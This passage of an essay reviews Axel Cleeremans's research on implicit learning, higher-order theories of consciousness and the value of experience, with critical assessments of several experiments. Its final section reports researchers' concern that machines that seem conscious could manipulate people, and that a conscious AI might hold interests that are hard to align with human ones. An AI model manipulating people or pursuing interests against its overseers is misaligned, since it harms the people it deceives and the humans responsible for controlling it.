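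Destrebecqz and Cleeremans had repeated their finding in 2003, which supports it but does not explain why others got a different result. Fu and colleagues found a possible explanation. Wilkinson and Shanks had paid people extra for doing well on the final tests, but Destrebecqz told Fu's team that the Brussels participants had received no such reward. So the team trained 56 students in China without a pause and offered half of them a bonus before the tests. Students without a bonus produced too much of the sequence when trying to avoid it, as in Brussels, while those offered one did not, as in London. In two further experiments, people offered a bonus still failed to avoid the sequence if it had been noisy or if they had trained for less time.

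This supports part of the 2001 result, but not the claim that people had no control, because even the unpaid group produced more of the sequence when asked to than when asked not to. A sceptic could add that if a bonus is enough to make people suppress their knowledge, they probably had conscious access to it all along and were not trying very hard. The later experiments are harder to dismiss in this way. People can probably learn a little more about a sequence than they can control, but the effect is smaller and more fragile than the 2001 study suggested.

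### Awareness as a matter of degree

Destrebecqz and Cleeremans had suggested that people who trained without a pause formed weaker memory traces that could influence their responses but that they could not control. By the time of the failed replications, Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez had already turned this suggestion into a general theory in *Implicit learning and consciousness*, a 2001 manuscript published as a book chapter in 2002. Jiménez worked at the University of Santiago de Compostela and had studied sequence learning with Cleeremans in the 1990s.

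Cleeremans and Jiménez thought both sides of the dispute were wrong. One side treated the mind as transparent, like that of the android Data in *Star Trek*, who can report everything that happens inside him. They put Shanks and St. John in this camp, along with Holender, the sceptic from Bertelson's old laboratory. The other side credited people with an inner zombie that can do everything the conscious mind does, but without consciousness. Cleeremans and Jiménez argued that both views leave consciousness with no function, and proposed that conscious and unconscious learning are the same process but differ in the quality of the representations it produces.

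They define a representation as a temporary pattern of activity in a network. Its quality has three parts. Strength is how many units take part and how active they are. Stability is how long the pattern lasts. Distinctiveness is how little it overlaps with the patterns for similar things. All three tend to increase with practice, and also over the fraction of a second someone spends processing a single item.

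Even a weak pattern influences behaviour, but only with help from the surroundings, as when the last two dots nudge someone towards the next key. People cannot control such a pattern because they cannot tell it apart from others. As the pattern improves, it can trigger a response by itself, and people can then notice it and hold it back. With a great deal of practice, it becomes so strong that they can no longer hold it back, though they can still become aware of it. A fluent reader, for example, cannot look at a word and decide not to read it. Control and awareness are therefore both greatest for patterns between these extremes, although awareness drops less than control for the strongest patterns.

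The theory explains, without adding a second learning system, why removing the pause should matter. It also explains why tests of awareness disagree, since each may detect representations of a different quality. Its weak point is measurement. In the 2001 study, the main evidence that a trace was weak was that people could not control it, but the weakness was supposed to explain that lack of control.

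Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter argue in *The self organizing consciousness* that psychology does not need unconscious representations, because learning that shapes conscious experience can account for adaptive behaviour. Two-system theories, by contrast, hold that implicit knowledge never becomes conscious, however strong it gets, and that a separate process has to build conscious knowledge. In one version, the unexpected-event hypothesis of Peter Frensch and colleagues, people notice something odd about their own behaviour, such as pressing a key before the dot appears, and start looking for a reason. If they find the sequence, they do so fairly suddenly.

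Esser and Haider (2017), in *The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge in a Serial Reaction Time Task*, tested the two ideas against each other. All participants saw about equal numbers of regular and random trials, some in separate short runs and others mixed together. Both groups learned about the same amount implicitly. Those with separate runs noticed more changes in how smoothly the task went, and in a third experiment they also gained more conscious knowledge of the sequence. If awareness depended only on strength, the two groups should have become equally aware. However, the third experiment used runs of 88 trials and the first used runs of only 22, so the researchers did not show that implicit learning was equal under the conditions that produced the difference in awareness.

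Other findings also suggest that strength, while it probably matters, is not sufficient for awareness. In *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, Esser, Lustig and Haider (2021) review studies in which people who became aware of a sequence suddenly got much faster. They also review a study in which swapping in a new sequence produced more conscious knowledge than the same amount of practice on a single one. Cleeremans later added a second layer of learning to his theory, in the radical plasticity thesis.

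### Old age and walking speed

The group defended unconscious learning but did not accept every claim about the unconscious. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported one of the best-known results in social psychology. They had students make sentences out of sets of words, and the students given words linked to old age afterwards walked down the corridor more slowly than the others. *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon* gives "wrinkles", "gray" and "Florida" as examples of these words.

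Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, tried to repeat this with more participants, and timed the walking automatically instead of by hand. The words had no effect on walking speed. In a second experiment, they led half of the experimenters to expect that people who had seen the old-age words would walk more slowly, and the other half to expect the opposite. The words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected it.

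Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the experimenters' expectations both play a part. They did not claim that the original effect was false. Bargh rejected the criticism in a blog post that March, saying that the experimenter in the original study had not known which words each participant had seen. If so, such expectations cannot explain the 1996 result, but they also cannot explain why the effect disappeared in the first Brussels experiment. *Social Priming Improves Cognitive Control in Elderly Adults* reports that some later attempts failed while others using similar methods succeeded.

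On his website, Cleeremans lists the paper under "Controversial", next to a 2010 reassessment of the theory that people make better decisions by thinking unconsciously. The doubts are consistent with the graded view, in which weak representations can slightly strengthen a response that the situation already favours but have little effect on their own. A few words about old age would need a much stronger effect to change how someone walks down a corridor.

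## The later positions: consciousness is learned, and it has a function

The simple recurrent network can learn a sequence, but it has no representation of the fact that it has learned. In his second position, Cleeremans tried to explain what else a system needs to be aware of what it knows.

Cleeremans had begun to turn towards consciousness by about 2000, and consciousness was part of his group's name by about 2006. His 1991 doctoral thesis was called "Mechanisms of implicit learning", and his 2001 thesis "Learning and consciousness: A graded, dynamic perspective". The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness held its fourth conference in Brussels in the summer of 2000, and Cleeremans later edited the resulting book. The EU project on measuring consciousness began in 2006, and he chaired a European research network on consciousness from 2007 to 2011. He used the name "radical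 plasticity thesis" for his theory in 2008 and gave the best-known version in a 2011 paper, *The Radical Plasticity Thesis: How the brain learns to be conscious*.

### The brain's theory about itself

The thesis is that a brain becomes conscious by learning. In *Radical Plasticity*, a description of the research from around 2015, Cleeremans says that the brain is always learning, unconsciously, to describe its own activity to itself, and that these descriptions are the basis of conscious experience. He calls consciousness the brain's "theory about itself", meaning an implicit theory, not thoughts in words. In its strongest form, the thesis is that a brain unable to learn about itself would have no experiences.

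This learning happens in three loops, and in each the brain tries to predict the effects of its own activity. It learns how its actions affect the world, as when a baby finds out that a pushed cup falls. It learns how its actions affect other people, as when crying brings a parent. It also learns how activity in one of its own regions affects activity in others.

How conscious a representation is then depends on two conditions. One is its quality, meaning its strength, stability and distinctiveness, as in the graded theory of 2002. The other is whether the system also has a metarepresentation, a representation of that representation. Esser and colleagues explain the second condition by distinguishing knowledge *within* a system from knowledge *for* it. A network that has learned a sequence has knowledge *within* it. This becomes knowledge *for* the system only once a second layer of learning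 takes the first layer's states as input and forms an attitude to them, such as knowing, hoping or believing. Both layers learn in the same gradual way.

This makes the thesis a higher-order theory of consciousness. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's original version, a mental state is conscious when one has a thought about being in that state. The higher-order thought need not itself be conscious, which avoids an endless series of thoughts about thoughts. Cleeremans adds that the brain must learn its higher-order states, and that they need not be thoughts in the ordinary sense.

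The thesis is closer to the rival unexpected-event hypothesis than the graded view was, because it now requires a second process to build conscious knowledge. But in Cleeremans's account this process is gradual, draws on what the first layer has learned, and does not depend on a deliberate search. Esser and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had noticed something unexpected learned a new sequence just as well as the one they had practised. This is a problem for Cleeremans's account, because a second layer that had been monitoring the first should have given the practised sequence some advantage.

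### A network that bets on another network

Antoine Pasquali, Bert Timmermans and Cleeremans built a working model of the second layer in 2010, using two connected neural networks. The first learns an ordinary task, such as recognising a pattern. The second receives a comparison of the first network's input and output, and uses it to place a high or low bet on whether the first network is right. It learns from how its bets turn out.

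The first network may be right most of the time before the second has learned to tell when it is right, so the system gives good answers but bets on them badly. Similarly, in some experiments, people who have learned a sequence implicitly often predict the next item correctly but bet little money on it, while those with conscious knowledge bet high when they are right and low when they are wrong. The team also used the model to reproduce the betting of a patient with blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex can respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

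The model shows that a system can learn to judge its own performance without a separate, ready-made faculty for doing so. It is weaker as a model of awareness, because bets measure awareness imperfectly. For example, a cautious person may bet low on an answer they are fairly sure of.

### RADICAL and HOTTEST

RADICAL, the group's first ERC project, set out to test four hypotheses: that consciousness depends on the quality of representations, on metarepresentations, on theory of mind (the ability to understand what others think and feel) and on learning. By the end of the project, the thesis had a new name, the self-organizing metarepresentational account (SOMA).

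CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* mentions about 20 experiments but gives no results, so it doesn't show which of the four hypotheses were supported. It repeats the theory almost word for word from the original plan. The project did produce research, including the coercion study, but that study was about the sense of agency and did not test whether brains learn to be conscious. I think RADICAL developed the theory more than it tested it.

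*Consciousness science*, a 2025 review by Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, cites an analysis of experiments on the leading theories of consciousness. Only 15% of the experiments ended up challenging a theory, and only 7% tested more than one theory at once. Adversarial collaborations such as HOTTEST are meant to help with this problem.

HOTTEST compares higher-order theories with one another, not with first-order theories such as global workspace theory. In global workspace theory, a state is conscious because the brain broadcasts it widely, and no further state has to represent it. The review describes a collaboration called ETHoS, apparently the same project, that covers four higher-order theories, including SOMA.

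According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, these theories disagree about how much detail the higher-order state contains and whether it can be wrong. On "sparse" theories, it only tracks something like the reliability of sensory information, while on "rich" theories it contains everything the person experiences. If someone's visual system signals red but their higher-order state represents green, some theories predict that they will see green, while others rule out such a complete mismatch. The team planned to use perceptual tests, brain imaging and hypnotic suggestion, and to replicate each new finding on data it had set aside.

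In October 2025 the review still described the project as ongoing. Even a clear result would show only which higher-order theory is best, not whether any of them is true. The case for higher-order theories in general rests on other evidence. For example, when researchers match conditions so that people perform equally well with and without awareness, brain activity tends to differ towards the front of the brain. Interfering with the prefrontal cortex can also change how confident people are in what they saw without making them less accurate. This fits the idea of a separate monitoring system, but confidence in an experience is not the same as the experience. Cleeremans and colleagues also concede that higher-order theories do not yet explain how one brain state "points at" another.

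### Why feeling might matter

The main objection to the second position is that a system might monitor itself without feeling anything. The betting network has learned to represent how well another network is doing, yet few people would say it has experiences. Either a small computer program like this is slightly conscious, or the theory needs something more than learned metarepresentations.

Cleeremans replied in the 2011 paper that experiences occur only in those who have also learned to care about some of their states more than others. The betting network can win or lose, but it has no preferences about how its own states feel. A critic can still ask why caring has to be felt, and the group tries to answer that question with its third position.

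Cleeremans and the Paris neuroscientist Catherine Tallon-Baudry (2022) argue that experiences have value in themselves for the person who has them, and that this is why people do some things and avoid others. They reject the view that experience is a by-product of brain activity with no effect on behaviour. They suggest that it works as a "mental currency" that lets people compare things as different as a hot bath and a promotion. Closer To Truth's *Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry's Functional Value* reports their hope that their account makes the "hard problem" of why brain activity feels like anything at all easier to solve, by turning it into a question about function. It also comments that this is unlikely to persuade people who are not materialists.

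The currency is valence, or whether an experience feels good or bad. Valence is different from intensity, since a mild itch and a severe burn are both unpleasant, and terror and joy can be equally intense. In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) treat valence as the most basic kind of value an experience can have for someone. They explain how valence could have evolved as follows.

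An animal cannot measure its own fitness, which depends on things like the size of the next generation's gene pool, so it needs rough internal signals. Thirst feels worse the longer it lasts, and this unpleasantness alerts the animal that something is wrong and pushes it to act. Other brain systems use these signals to learn and to make trade-offs. Rats, for example, will put up with cold to reach tastier food.

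Eventually the feelings become goals in themselves. Sweetness once led people to scarce energy, but now they eat sugar for pleasure even when it harms them. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the economic principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Pursuing feelings for their own sake would explain why people go BASE jumping, though it does little to help them survive.

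They also point to pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people can tell where they are injured but do not mind. These patients show no distress and may not protect themselves, even from lasting damage. Detecting an injury is therefore not enough to make someone look after their body. In a series of studies by Skora and colleagues, people also seem to have needed to be aware of a signal, even one as simple as a shape, to learn which actions it made worthwhile.

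One difficulty is that evaluation may not need feeling. *Consciousness at sea* cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who notes that even bacteria approach some things and withdraw from others. It also describes a circuit in sea slugs and their relatives that labels what they sense as rewarding or aversive and strengthens their memories of it, though the circuit may have too few neurons to produce feelings.

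Moncoucy and colleagues accept that an unconscious system could in principle do the same signalling, but they answer that people pursue the experiences themselves. Someone who wants chocolate wants the taste, and is not trying to stimulate their opioid receptors. This describes human motivation well, but I find it only partly convincing, because an unfeeling system could also come to pursue its internal reward signal at the expense of whatever the signal was for. The team regards this as a logical possibility that does not describe how evolution went, which may be right but needs evidence.

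### Faces, teapots and rewards

EXPERIENCE, the second ERC project, is meant to supply some. Three of its claims are that all conscious perception has a valence, that only conscious perception does, and that only felt experience can motivate intentional action.

The last two claims go against some well-known results. In 2005 Piotr Winkielman and colleagues reported that thirsty people drank more after being shown happy faces than after angry ones, although they had not consciously seen the expressions and reported no change in how they felt. In 2007 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues found that people squeezed a handgrip harder for a pound than for a penny, even when a picture of the coin appeared too briefly for them to report which coin it was.

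Studies of this kind usually show a picture for a few hundredths of a second and then cover it with another, called a mask, which may itself disrupt what people perceive. Lanfranco, Canales-Johnson and colleagues avoided masks in *Minimal exposure durations reveal visual processing priorities for different stimulus attributes* (2024) by using a display that can show an image for less than a thousandth of a second. They ran six main experiments with 32 people in each.

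In the first, a face appeared on one side of the screen and a scrambled version of it on the other, for 0.8 to 6.2 milliseconds. The face was upright or upside down, and fearful or neutral. People reported which side the face was on and whether it showed emotion, then rated how clearly they had seen it. The researchers measured awareness by how well these ratings tracked whether people had located the face correctly.

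| Result in the first experiment | Shortest exposure |
|---|---|
| People located the face better than chance | 1.7 ms (2.6 ms for upright fearful faces) |
| Their clarity ratings tracked their accuracy | 1.7 ms for upright faces, 2.6 ms for inverted ones |
| They located upright faces better than inverted ones | 4.4 ms |
| They identified emotion better in upright faces | 5.3 ms |

Fearful faces were no easier to find than neutral ones. In a later experiment with EEG, two standard brain responses to emotion appeared only at the longest exposure, 6.2 milliseconds. Lanfranco and colleagues concluded that awareness arises together with detection and reported no evidence of subliminal perception.

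Inverted faces are a small exception in the table. People located them better than chance at 1.7 milliseconds, but their ratings tracked their accuracy only from 2.6 milliseconds. The team called the two sets of thresholds roughly similar, which is reasonable if the awareness measure is the noisier of the two, but the gap could also reflect unconscious detection.

CORDIS's mid-term summary of EXPERIENCE interprets the study as showing that perceiving emotion requires awareness, but the paper only raises the possibility that some kinds of processing do. The study measured awareness of the face in general, not of its emotion. It also tested whether people could recognise an expression, not whether the expression affected their mood or behaviour, so it does not directly contradict Winkielman's result.

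The method is also disputed. Mamassian and Wexler (2026), in *The meaningfulness of searching for minimal exposure duration to understand visual perception*, point out that the eye adds up light over short periods, so a briefer flash looks fainter. They tested this with three people, using the same kind of face images. A face shown for 2.8 milliseconds at full contrast looked like one shown for twice as long at 45% contrast, close to the expected 50%. In their view, the Brussels experiments in effect varied contrast.

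The *Reply* by Lanfranco, Amerio and colleagues (2026) agreed that duration changes the intensity of an image but argued that this does not undermine the order in which abilities appear. In a new experiment with 18 people, upright faces were still easier to find than inverted ones. The team found no significant difference in how much contrast the two seemed to have, although the comparison was too weak to show that the contrasts were equal. The dispute matters less for EXPERIENCE than for vision science, because if detection and awareness begin together, they do so whether one measures the threshold in milliseconds or in contrast.

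The claim that all conscious perception has a valence depends more on another paper, first circulated as a preprint, in which Mentec, Ivanchei and Cleeremans (2026) asked whether people have slight likes and dislikes, or "micro-valences", even for ordinary objects. In all, 149 people judged 120 pictures of everyday things. In one study they picked the odd one out, and in another they arranged the pictures in space by similarity. To measure valence, the researchers also asked them which objects they would like to keep, or give away, as a birthday present.

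People tended to see objects as more alike when they valued them similarly. According to CORDIS, when people chose the odd one out of three objects of the same kind, such as teapots, they tended to pick the one they liked most or least. The researchers compared these judgments with the internal activity of neural networks trained to classify images and found that shared visual features did not fully explain the link.

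CORDIS calls this strong support for the claim that every conscious perception has a valence. I think it moderately supports a weaker claim, that liking often affects how people compare objects. A pattern across 120 objects cannot show that each one had a valence for everyone who saw it. People who have to choose between three similar teapots may also fall back on which one they like, even if they felt nothing about them at first glance. Everyone could see the pictures clearly, so the study does not show whether unconscious perception has a valence too.

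According to CORDIS, the group has completed two studies of motivation in which people made an effort for a reward only if they consciously saw it, contrary to earlier findings such as Pessiglione's. CORDIS gives no designs or numbers, so the studies are not yet strong evidence against published experiments. A further study found that people adjust their behaviour when they only believe that two responses are in conflict, as they do when the conflict is real. This shows that beliefs affect behaviour, which few people doubt, but it does not show that the feeling of conflict causes the adjustment.

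A decisive experiment on motivation would have to vary the reward and check on every trial whether the person saw it. The group's claim would be wrong if people worked harder for larger rewards even when a sensitive test showed they had not seen them. To support the claim, a study that found no such effect would need enough participants to rule out one as large as Pessiglione found. Even then, a reward too faint to see may also be too faint to motivate anyone, whether or not motivation requires consciousness. The best test would therefore compare seen and unseen rewards that people can identify equally accurately, as in the experiments on blindsight. For emotion, researchers would also have to measure changes in mood or behaviour, not just whether people can name an expression.

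### Artificial intelligence

Cleeremans does not think current AI systems are conscious. In their October 2025 review, he, Liad Mudrik and Anil Seth say there is nothing it is like for GPT-5 to have a conversation, and they expect intelligence and consciousness to keep diverging as AI improves. They leave open whether a machine could be conscious, since this depends on whether the right computation is enough or a living body is also needed. They advise against trying to build a conscious machine, because people could easily copy it and create suffering on a huge scale, and because it might have interests of its own and be harder to align with human ones. They also worry that systems that only seem conscious could manipulate people or draw moral concern away from humans and animals. In *The value of consciousness*, published two weeks later, Cleeremans and his co-authors call it "improbable"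 that large language models have experiences, because they lack the right kind of sensitivity to their own states and do not care about them. This argument relies on the group's own theory that experience requires both, so its strength depends on the evidence for that claim.
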